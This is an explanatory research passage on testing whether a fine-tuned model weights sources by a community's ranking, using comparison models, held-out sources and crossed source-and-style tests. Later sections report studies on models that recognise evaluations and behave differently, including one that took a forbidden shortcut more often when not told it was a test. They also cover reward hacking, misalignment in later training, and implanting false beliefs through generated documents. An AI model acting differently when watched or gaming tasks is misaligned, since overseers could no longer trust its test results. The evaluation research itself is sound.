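The network then gives all the models the same tests. These invented values of Kendall's tau show a result that would be hard to explain by anything except the ranking in the training data.

| Model | Agreement with the network's ranking | Agreement with the ranking in its own training data |
|---|---|---|
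| Untrained | 0.4 | none to compare |
| Trained on the network's ranking | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | none to compare |
| Reversed | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shuffled | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the balanced model also scored 0.8, the improvement would have come from the texts themselves and not from the ranking in the data. If the reversed model stayed at 0.3, the training could do little more than strengthen preferences the model already had. That result would be a concern for a community with unusual priorities, because its ranking may be closer to the reversed one than to the model's starting point.

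Each version needs several training runs, since the random order of the examples can also affect the outcome. This is practical for small models. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about 4 billion parameters in less than an hour per run on one graphics card. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, here 16 million.

### A preference that nobody asked for

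Song and colleagues ran the clearest experiment with comparison models, to find out how the shopping preferences they had measured could arise. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two products, using direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training.

In each of the 5,000 training pairs, one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other, and the better response was to choose that product. The researchers removed the real shop names and gave the two products invented sources, such as Kelto and Varnis. They designated one source in each invented pair as the target, which accompanied the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the training pairs, depending on the version. Both sources appeared in every prompt and equally often in each position.

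The test used new shopping requests, each with two products that met the same requirements, so the source gave no reason to choose either one. Each pair of products appeared in all four combinations of order and label. The table gives the range across the three models, averaged over three pairs of invented sources.

| Training | How often the model chose the target source |
|---|---|
| None | about 50% |
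| Target had the better product in 50% of pairs | about 50% |
| Target had the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1% to 75.1% |
| Target had the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5% to 28.5% |

The names were invented, so the models had no associations with them beforehand, and the products were the same in every version. Only the link between source and quality can explain the differences.

The training data included no statement that one source deserved more trust. The preferred response depended only on the requirements, and a model could have learned to check those and ignore the source. The relief network could create an unwanted preference in the same way. Its raters might favour complete answers, and press articles might supply the more complete answer in 80% of the pairs because volunteers write short notes. The training would then push the model towards the press, against the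 network's stated priority, even though no rater had expressed a view about sources. The network can check for this in advance by counting how often each source accompanies the preferred answer.

Song and colleagues suspect that models' existing preferences may have a similar origin. Among the 20 sources that each model saw most often, those whose items met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish what was in the models' original training data.

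A repeat of the training used Amazon as the target, paired with eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. When products were equally suitable, the models chose Amazon 53.7% to 62.7% of the time before training. Balanced training brought this rate to between 49.7% and 51.9%, so a community can weaken an unwanted preference by balancing its data. Reversed training lowered the rate to between 17.7% and 25.3%.

The Amazon results also show why a before-and-after comparison needs a balanced-training comparison alongside it. Tulu-3-8B-SFT chose Amazon over Etsy 62.7% of the time before training, 51.0% after balanced training, and 82.5% after training in which Amazon had the better product in 80% of pairs. The link between Amazon and better products therefore made a difference of 31.5 points. The before-and-after change is only about 20 points because it also includes the drop that balanced training alone produced.

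The test used the same source names as the training, so the experiment can't show whether a model would apply what it learned about Kelto to a similar source that wasn't in its training.

### Learning more from a source that was right before

Song and colleagues' models had both sources in the prompt. A community may also want its priorities to govern how much a model learns from each source during training, so that a fact from a field report changes the model's later answers more than the same fact from a newspaper. Testing this requires changing the source labels in the training data.

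Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did so with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, in work they first released in 2023. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases. A short definition linked each alias to a name. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the alias xyz stands for Cleopatra, and qwerty is a tag that plays the part of the source. The experiment had two stages:

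1. The model trained on definitions and, separately, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag were always right. If xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with another tag were always wrong, so the answers never fitted the person named.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so the model gained nothing in training by treating the tags differently.

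When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on some examples changed how much the model learned from later ones. The model had become about equally good at predicting the text of both kinds of definition, but it made more use of the ones tagged reliable to answer questions.

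The controls make it unlikely that anything but the tags' records caused the difference. The tags were random strings, and the researchers drew new ones for each of 20 runs, so neither could have had a meaning from earlier training. As a baseline, some aliases had questions but no definition. After the first stage, the model did better than this baseline on aliases with right definitions and slightly worse on those with wrong ones. The model still got some answers right for aliases that were not in its training data, since some questions, such as those about gender, are easy to guess.

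The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the first tag more than right definitions with the second. A model that learned to favour field reports this strongly might absorb a field worker's typing error more readily than a newspaper's correct figure.

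Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effects as "small but significant". The effects were noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters, and grew with model size. They also appeared in other language models and in a small image-recognition network. But they depended on details such as word order, and vanished when the name came before the alias. All the datasets were artificial, and the researchers have no conclusive explanation for the effects.

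One result doesn't fit the explanation that the model learned to favour the reliable source. In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that was new to the model. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They say they are unsure why. Perhaps the first stage reduced what the model absorbed from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Whatever the cause, the relief network should include an unfamiliar source in its tests, because a model could absorb more from field reports than from the press and still absorb most from an organisation that nobody has rated.

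In the same experiment, with the standard word order, a linear probe on the model's activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. The tag had affected what the model learned, but apparently could not be read from the activations when the model answered. A probe for the source of a memorised fact could therefore find nothing even if the source had mattered during training.

#### Later findings

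*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on generated documents that asserted a false claim, and had Claude edit the documents to look more or less credible. The people and institutions making the claim had little effect on how strongly the models believed it. Consistency across the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat. This is discouraging for a community that hopes naming a trusted institution will be enough to make a model believe a document, but it doesn't contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Their tags had appeared with correct or incorrect claims about other facts earlier in the same training, whereas the edited documents relied on signs of credibility the model already recognised.

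Training can also make a model give heavy weight to a single marker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that each began with a false fact inside a "facts" tag, so that it would treat any new fact in such a tag as if it had learned the fact in its original training. The method worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately in some evaluations but not in others, and the model treated more of the facts as true as the number of training facts grew.

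Other researchers have attached sources to text during pretraining. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each page's web address needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that sufficiently fine-grained ones do. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that adding such information can harm performance when the model has only a short text from which to infer what kind of text it is. These experiments measure how fast and how well a model learns. An address could speed up learning just by indicating a page's subject or style, so the results provide no evidence that the model relies more on claims from some addresses than from others.

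### A learned rule or a memorised list

Suppose the network trains its model on conflicts between ten field teams and ten newspapers. The model could learn to favour field teams over newspapers in general, or it could memorise which of the twenty sources to favour by name. Tests with the same twenty sources can't distinguish the two, even with new questions. Tests with field teams and newspapers that were held out of the training data can, because the model can't have memorised them.

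As with probes, the label of a held-out source has to show the model what kind of source it is. If the training included field teams 1 to 10, the label "Field team 14" is enough, but a volunteer's surname alone is not. The invented results below show what three kinds of learning would produce. Each figure is the share of swaps in which the model follows the field source over a newspaper.

| Field source in the test | Memorised names | Learned the words "field team" | Learned a rule about first-hand counts |
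|---|---|---|---|
| Field team 3, from the training data | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Field team 14, held out | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| "Volunteer who counted in the school", held out | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The comparison models should take these tests too. If the untrained model already follows the volunteer 80% of the time, the last row is not evidence that training produced the weighting. A reversed model that has learned a rule should prefer the newspaper even when both sources are new to it.

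The number of held-out sources matters more than the number of questions about each. Four hundred swaps with field team 14 give a precise result for that team, but the network wants to know how the model will weight the next team it sends out. It can rotate the held-out sources as it would for a probe, but here each rotation requires training another model.

Some communities want a model to memorise a list of ratings. Wikipedia's editors judge sources one at a time, and you can't tell from a newspaper's name whether they have deprecated it. If a model learned that they deprecate the *Daily Mail* and extended the verdict to every tabloid, it would assign ratings that the editors never gave. When the target is a list like this, the trained model should often treat a held-out source the same way the untrained model does.

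### Training on some source types and testing on others

Schuster and colleagues used held-out source types when they tried to stop repetition from overturning Gemma-3-4B's source preferences. They wanted the model to apply its existing preferences even when one claim appeared twice, not to learn a new ranking.

They made two copies of the model and left one unchanged. The other trained on pairs of prompts, one with two conflicting tables and one in which a table appeared twice. The training penalised the copy for departing from the original model's answer probabilities, using this formula:

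loss = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

In both terms, the reference is the original model's answer to the prompt *without* the repeated table. The first term preserves the existing preferences, and the second teaches the copy to answer as though the table weren't repeated. A short final round used only the first term.

The training prompts covered 12 invented entities and attributed their tables only to newspapers and private persons. The test covered 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The results are averages over seven runs, each with different training entities.

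| Test | Original model | After training, with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Government over no source: preference without repetition | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government over no source: shift caused by repetition | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Government over social media: preference without repetition | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Government over social media: shift caused by repetition | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

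Repetition lost most of its effect on source types that were not in the training data, so the model seems to have learned something general about repeated tables. But the source preferences changed more than the goal allowed. The preference for government over no source shrank by more than a quarter, and the small preference for government over social media nearly tripled.

The column on the right shows the combined effect of training and an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources. The instruction alone did not restore the original ranking in untrained Gemma models, so the training probably contributed a good deal. Measuring how much would require comparing results with neither change, the instruction alone, the training alone, and both. A community that changes its prompt while training its model would need the same comparison to separate the two effects.

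### Training a model to follow credibility labels

A community can also keep its ranking outside the model. In credibility-aware generation, each retrieved document has a label of high, medium or low credibility, and the model is trained to use these labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* after finding that models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of such labels without such training.

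The researchers built about 15,000 training examples in which the label depended only on a document's relevance to the question. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answer and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They then tested the models on labels based on other criteria. In one test set, outdated documents got lower labels. In another, articles from reputable news sites were labeled "high" and fake articles written by language models were labeled "low".

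A comparison model was trained on the same data without the labels or the explanations. These are the shares of correct answers for versions of Llama 2 7B, all tested with labels in the prompt.

| Version | Outdated documents | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Trained without labels | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Trained with labels and explanations | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement on outdated documents required the labels and explanations, but about three quarters of the improvement on fake news came from training that included neither. The remaining six points, measured on 480 questions, are close to what chance could produce. Without the comparison model, the rise on fake news from 21.3% to 44.2% would have looked like strong evidence that the model had learned to respect source labels.

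The test also can't show whether the model follows the labels or identifies the true articles some other way, because the articles labelled "high" were the true ones. The relief network could check this by swapping the labels on a sample of documents. A model that has learned to follow labels should then prefer the article marked "high", even if it is the fake one.

With this approach, the network can lower its rating of a newspaper by changing a label instead of retraining the model, and it can add a new field team by giving it a label. But the model learns to follow labels in general, so anyone who can write them controls the weighting.

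A brief search of preprints found no successor to this method that uses a community's own ranking, and no study that trains a model on a named community's source priorities and then measures the resulting source weights.

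## How can real weighting be told apart from imitation of a community's style?

Suppose the relief network's model now agrees closely with the network's ranking, while the comparison model trained on the reversed ranking favours the press. The ranking in the training data evidently made the difference, but the network still doesn't know whether the model learned to favour field reports as a source or only their style. Field workers write differently from journalists, using "HH" for households and times such as "0600". If the preferred answers in the training data follow field reports, they also follow texts in that style, so reversing the ranking reverses the preferred style along with the preferred source.

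### Four explanations of a good score

The model may weight sources as the network does. It may instead imitate the network's style, favouring texts that read like field reports and writing answers that sound like the staff's, regardless of who the source was. It may cite field reports out of habit but draw its conclusions from other sources. Or it may detect that it is being tested and give the answer the test seems to reward, but behave differently in ordinary use.

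These explanations predict different results when the network changes the test. An unfamiliar task in the table is one that looks nothing like the training examples, such as writing a loading list for a lorry taking blankets to the school.

| Explanation | Source labels swapped | Style removed from the texts | Citations forbidden | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sources as the network does | Conclusion moves with the field label | Little change | Conclusion still follows the field report | Preference carries over |
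| Imitates the style | Conclusion stays with the text that reads like a field report | Preference disappears | Little change | House vocabulary, but a weak or erratic preference |
| Cites favoured names by habit | Citation moves with the field label, conclusion does not | Little change | No sign of a preference remains | Citations if the format has room for them, no effect on the conclusion |
| Recognises the test | Conclusion moves with the field label | Little change | Conclusion still follows the field report | Preference weakens if the task does not look like a test |

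A label swap exposes style imitation. It also exposes habitual citation, provided the network scores the conclusion and ignores the citation, which the model may have added after reaching that conclusion. But in three of the four columns, a model that recognises the test gives the same results as one that really weights its sources, so the network needs separate tests for recognition. A model can also combine these behaviours, in which case the network needs to know how much each contributes.

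### Varying source and style independently

In a crossed design, every source label appears with every style. The network could write a short text, in two styles, reporting that 400 families were in the school. The field version reads "HH count 400 as of 0600, ground floor full". The neutral version reads "At six this morning, 400 families were in the school and the ground floor was full". Each version appears once under the field label and once under the press label, always alongside the same ministry bulletin, which gives the number as 250. The network records how often the model answers 400.

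These made-up results are for three models:

| Version of the text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field label, field style | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Field label, neutral style | 78% | 45% | 40% |
| Press label, field style | 35% | 75% | 40% |
| Press label, neutral style | 33% | 40% | 40% |

In ordinary use, field reports come in field style and press articles do not, so the network would see only the first and last rows. There the three models look much alike, with gaps of 47, 40 and 40 points. The middle rows tell them apart. The source effect is the average with the field label minus the average with the press label, and the style effect is the average in field style minus the average in neutral style. For model A:

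source effect = (80 + 78)/2 − (35 + 33)/2 = 45 points

style effect = (80 + 35)/2 − (78 + 33)/2 = 2 points

Model A responds to who reported the number. Model B has a source effect of 5 points and a style effect of 35, so it responds mostly to how the report sounds.

Even with 200 independent cases per version, the 95% confidence interval for model A's style effect runs from about −4 to 8 points.

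Model C's source and style effects both average 20 points, but those averages are misleading because source and style interact. The field label makes a difference of 40 points when the text is in field style and none when it is neutral. If a new volunteer wrote a field report in full sentences, Model C would therefore give it no extra weight for its field label.

Real models also show interactions between source and style. The switch from the spiritual leader to the scientist that Guan found with physics vocabulary came mostly from lower ratings for the leader. The leader's ratings fell in all 12 combinations of model and question format, by 0.40 to 4.60 points on the seven-point scale, while the scientist's rose in ten, by at most 0.89. For Claude Haiku 4.5, answering as itself, the scientist was 1.02 points behind on the spiritual wording and 0.97 ahead on the physics wording. The average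 source effect is almost zero, although the source made a difference of about a point in each style. The network should therefore report the source effect separately for each style before averaging.

Liao and Cao crossed outlet names with the wording of the evidence. They wrote two versions of each news article, with the same facts and nearly the same length. One attributed its claims to named people and public records, and the other used anonymous "sources say" phrases and sensational framing. In their main model, the better wording raised the log-odds of calling the outlet credible by 3.29 for respected outlets and 3.21 for the others, so outlet and wording hardly interacted. The difference between the two groups of outlets was about 5.8, or 1.8 times the effect of wording. A respected outlet with the poor wording still had about an 83% probability of being called credible, while a less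 respected one with the good wording had about 27%.

When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the wording and hardly at all on the outlet, so the model was able to use the wording. The wording might have more influence if the question were about the facts in the article instead of the outlet's credibility. Across seven models, the effect of the outlet's name ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 times that of the wording, and in one model the page layout mattered about as much as the name.

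#### Making a neutral version

A language model can produce the neutral texts quickly, but it may change more than the style. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Instructing the models to preserve certainty made these changes less frequent but did not eliminate them.

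If the neutral version turns "about 400, not all floors checked" into "400", the test compares a cautious text with a confident one. A source-weighting model might then seem to respond to style when it is actually responding to the difference in certainty. The network could have the software rewrite both versions and ask a field worker to confirm that numbers, dates and doubts were kept. Repeated rewriting is best avoided because, in the medical texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

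### How raters mistake style for substance

Style can also affect the score by influencing the people who judge the model's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported an early example in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned smaller models on conversations with ChatGPT, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better.

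On targeted tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, however, training on the broad imitation data did not improve the base models and sometimes made them worse. One imitation model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview and a list, but the explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time missed such errors because the answers were confident and well structured.

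Narrow training worked better. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question improved considerably on that kind of question. For the relief network, this suggests that training on thousands of general answers in the staff's voice would mostly teach the model that voice, and that examples of resolved source conflicts are more likely to teach it how the staff weigh sources.

The imitation models are now very old, but later work has found the same weakness in raters, particularly with citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from AI systems with web search. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the statistical model of their choices). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If the network's preference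 training relied on raters like these, it would reward citing field reports whether or not they supported the answer.

Expert raters seem to judge citations better. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and preferred those whose citations supported the text. They also favoured long answers less than Search Arena's users did (0.14 against 0.33). Hou, Daumé and colleagues later analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), controlling for length and content. A response whose sources were one standard deviation more varied was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with more citations in total was 3.5 points less likely. The network's field staff may therefore be less easily swayed by references than the general public, though that needs checking.

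Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four models, which could not open the cited sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the style bias of model judges at 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models trained on plainly formatted text. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presented model judges with the same scientific ideas in different writing styles and found that style affected their verdicts.

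### Taking the style out of the answer

The simplest precaution is to ask for an answer that leaves no room for style or citations. The relief model can reply with a number, a yes or no, or a choice between two routes. If the field report gives 400 families and the press 250, an answer of 400 counts as following the field report. But a short answer may differ from the conclusion the model would reach in a full reply, so the network should also extract the figures from some ordinary answers and check that they match the short ones.

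Some questions need more than a number. If a coordinator asks whether a road is safe, the answer may be that cars can pass but lorries should wait. For such questions, someone who won't take part in the judging can reduce each answer to one plain sentence, keeping any doubts and removing the references. Members then compare the sentence with the source texts and decide whether their priorities lead to that conclusion.

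The judges should not know whether a colleague or a model wrote the conclusion. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked 510 people to evaluate news comments with and without logical fallacies, and varied whether a label credited the comments to a human, an AI or both. The labels biased people's judgements of identical text more than they biased those of language models.

Having community members judge both the original answers and the neutralised conclusions shows how much style contributes to their approval. In a made-up example, members approve 85% of the trained model's original answers and 60% of the untrained model's. After neutralisation, the figures are 72% and 60%. The apparent improvement falls from 25 points to 12, so about half of it came from the wording.

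### Models that learn a community's text

Research on models of online communities suggests that tone is easier to reproduce than judgement. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), models simulated the reactions of 207 Reddit forums. Naming the forum brought Gemini 3.1 Pro much closer to each community's general attitudes and mix of tones, but the models simulated reactions to particular events less well. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether models could predict which comments a community would approve of. The researchers fine-tuned two 4-billion-parameter models on pooled data from 15 communities and on each community separately, and also prompted models without fine-tuning. The models had difficulty identifying what the communities valued.

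The results of these two studies make it risky to infer from a model's style that it has learned a community's standards, but they don't show that fine-tuning teaches style first and standards later. Neither study measured source weight, and a forum's overall mix of tones is easier to match than any single reaction because it is an average over many comments.

Two older studies show how to test weighting and style separately. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on communities concerned with dieting and body image. They checked whether the models matched the communities' tone and toxicity, then gave the models a psychological questionnaire about eating disorders, which revealed differences in unhealthy beliefs between the communities. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) trained models on open-ended answers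 typical of Reddit communities but tested them with multiple-choice surveys. In one version, the survey topics did not occur in the training data. A relief network could similarly train a model on prose about shelter and test it with multiple-choice questions in which sources conflict about roads, if the network's priorities cover both topics.

### How deep does the weighting go?

A model that has only learned to reproduce certain answers should fail at tasks that require indirect use of what it learned. *Believe It or Not* developed tests of this kind for facts. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that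 treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

One study tested for three properties of a deeply held belief. Generality means that the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for an oven, answer questions about bakery safety and estimate the maintenance costs of bakeries. Robustness means that the model maintains the claim under scrutiny, for instance when it is told to disregard false training, asked to find errors in a text that repeats the claim, or made to debate another model for four turns. The third property is that the model's activations represent the claim in the same way as true statements.

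Prompts produced general beliefs, but these often collapsed when challenged. Direct edits almost always did badly. Fine-tuning on documents usually produced beliefs that were both general and robust, except for the most implausible claims. Even then, the results depended on the test. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

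Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims implanted by prompts or documents as true, but a stricter type of probe identified most of the false claims implanted in a smaller model. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in that model, and trained probes to separate true from false on all subjects but one, which they used for testing. The probes missed the most plausible false claims, including all those about events later than the model's original training data. The implanted true claims were a needed control, because without them a probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a claim came from generated documents.

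The same three properties suggest tests for a source weight:

| Property | Test for the relief network's model |
|---|---|
| Generality | Give it a field report of 400 families and a press report of 250, ask for a blanket order at two per family, and see whether it orders 800 or 500 |
| Robustness | Have another model argue that journalists are better trained and more independent than volunteers, then repeat the conflict |
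| Internal representation | Check whether a probe trained on source preferences the model already had also ranks field reports above the press |

The tests need some changes because a priority can have exceptions, unlike the baking temperature of a cake. A good argument should sometimes change the answer. If the challenger points out that 4,000 families cannot fit in twelve rooms, a model that still insists on the field report is following the label too rigidly. The robustness test should include both valid and empty objections, with members deciding which is which. *Believe It or Not* covered only isolated facts and notes that connected systems of beliefs and norms may behave differently, which matters here because a source ranking is closer to a norm.

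Direct questions don't show whether a model applies a weighting across tasks, so that needs a separate test. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models expressed an implanted belief when asked but often failed to use it in tasks. The researchers had to change the training method to make the belief more readily available. A relief model could likewise explain correctly why field reports come first, then order 500 blankets without giving those reports priority.

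Passing all the behavioural tests may not be enough if the model will undergo further training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, and models that learn it can start to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The documents were meant to prevent this wider harmful behaviour. In tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*, the trained model endorsed the new view in direct questions, related tasks and debates.

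When Jose and Stastny then taught the model to reward hack, it became more harmful than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Putting the same idea in the prompt during the later training did prevent the harm. In another experiment, documents that created a new association, instead of overriding an old one, influenced later training as intended.

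The experiment tested one model and a very different kind of belief, but it gives the network a reason to repeat its tests after every round of fine-tuning, even rounds unrelated to sources. The risk may be greater for priorities that contradict the model's existing associations with a name, such as ranking a famous newspaper last, than for a preference between two field teams it had never encountered.

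### When the model recognises the test

Conflict tests can look artificial, because a relief worker's search results rarely include two equally long texts about an invented school that differ only in one number. Models can often detect signs that a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six models' activations, and in every model the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. As with the credibility probes, differences in vocabulary may explain some of this separation, and the models may not act on the difference.

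*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an example of the second pattern. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

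The models' beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether they noticed that they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour. The two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. But a conflict test can also be interpreted in different ways. A model might choose the newspaper if it thinks the test measures resistance to misinformation, or the field report if it thinks the test measures loyalty to the network.

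The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that stating they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise argues that researchers must specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measured. Published figures can obscure this distinction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, behaviour had changed.

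Adding one sentence to a prompt can directly measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in a programming task 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author describes these results, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

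The relief network could add "This is a test of which sources you rely on" to half of its label swaps, and a harmless sentence of the same length to the other half. If the source effect rises from 45 points with the harmless sentence to 60 with the test sentence, the model behaves differently when told it is being tested, and its ordinary test scores may be inflated too. If the effect is the same in both halves, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the test in both.

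The test should therefore also hide some swaps in realistic requests. It can use questions that coordinators really asked, along with the pages the search returned, and change only the source labels. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even replays of real conversations when the simulated results contain inconsistencies. Here, a press article with a field report's file number would be one. If the source effect is 45 points in the artificial test and 43 in the replays, the model's recognition of the test is unlikely to explain much of the effect. A drop to 15 would suggest that recognition matters more, although messier texts could also reduce the effect.

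None of these studies looked at source weighting, so it is unknown whether models change it when they recognise a test. The small open models that most communities can afford to train may be less likely to do so than the largest models, since larger models appear to be better at recognising tests.

### Can style and standards be separated?

The crossed design may be wrong to treat style as a distraction, because style is often evidence. A field report that gives the time of the count and the floors that nobody checked follows the network's standards, and those details are also part of the style of field reports. In Liao and Cao's experiment, too, the better wording contained named sources and public records, which a careful reader ought to value. A model that responded to such features would be doing what the community does.

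The objection is correct that the ideal style effect may not be zero, but the network can still interpret a model's style effect by running the same crossed test on its members and comparing the results. Suppose the members' choices show a source effect of 40 points and a style effect of 10. Model B, with a source effect of 5 and a style effect of 35, is then far from the community on both. Model A's style effect of 2 is slightly too low, perhaps because the model ignores details that members notice.

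The network can also separate the features of the style that carry information from those that carry almost none. Informative features include the time of a count or an admission that part of the building was closed. Features such as "HH" or the order of the headings add little information and are easy for an outsider to copy. Members can say which features would change their verdict. The target should include rules for those features, for example that a dated count outweighs an undated one, and the neutral version of a text should retain the features themselves. The rest can vary freely in the test. Without this division, a model could pass by responding to technical-sounding language, which Pradhan and Goley found to be highly persuasive even when the statistics were impossible.

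Rewriting texts to remove a community's style probably works better for some communities than for others. *The Language of Approval* (2025) describes programs trained to predict which Reddit posts would get positive feedback. Programs trained on a single forum helped most where the forum's discussions were distinctive in meaning, while a program trained on all forums together did better where a forum stood out mainly for unusual vocabulary. Removing unusual vocabulary should do little harm, but rewriting a text from a forum with a distinctive way of reasoning could remove what its members judge.

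Some combinations of source and style are also suspicious in themselves. Guan suggests that the spiritual leader's loss of credibility on physics statements can be read as a penalty for speaking outside his field. Members of the relief network might similarly suspect that a ministry bulletin written in a volunteer's shorthand is a forgery. An interaction between source and style in the model's results is therefore a fault only if the members' own choices don't show it.

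Some community standards can't be met in a neutral style. An AskHistorians answer rewritten without its detail and academic citations, for example, would no longer meet the forum's standard. An experimenter can still swap the names of the cited historians and leave everything else in place. This measures how much weight the model gives to the names, but it doesn't separate the weight given to scholarly style from the weight given to the scholarship itself.
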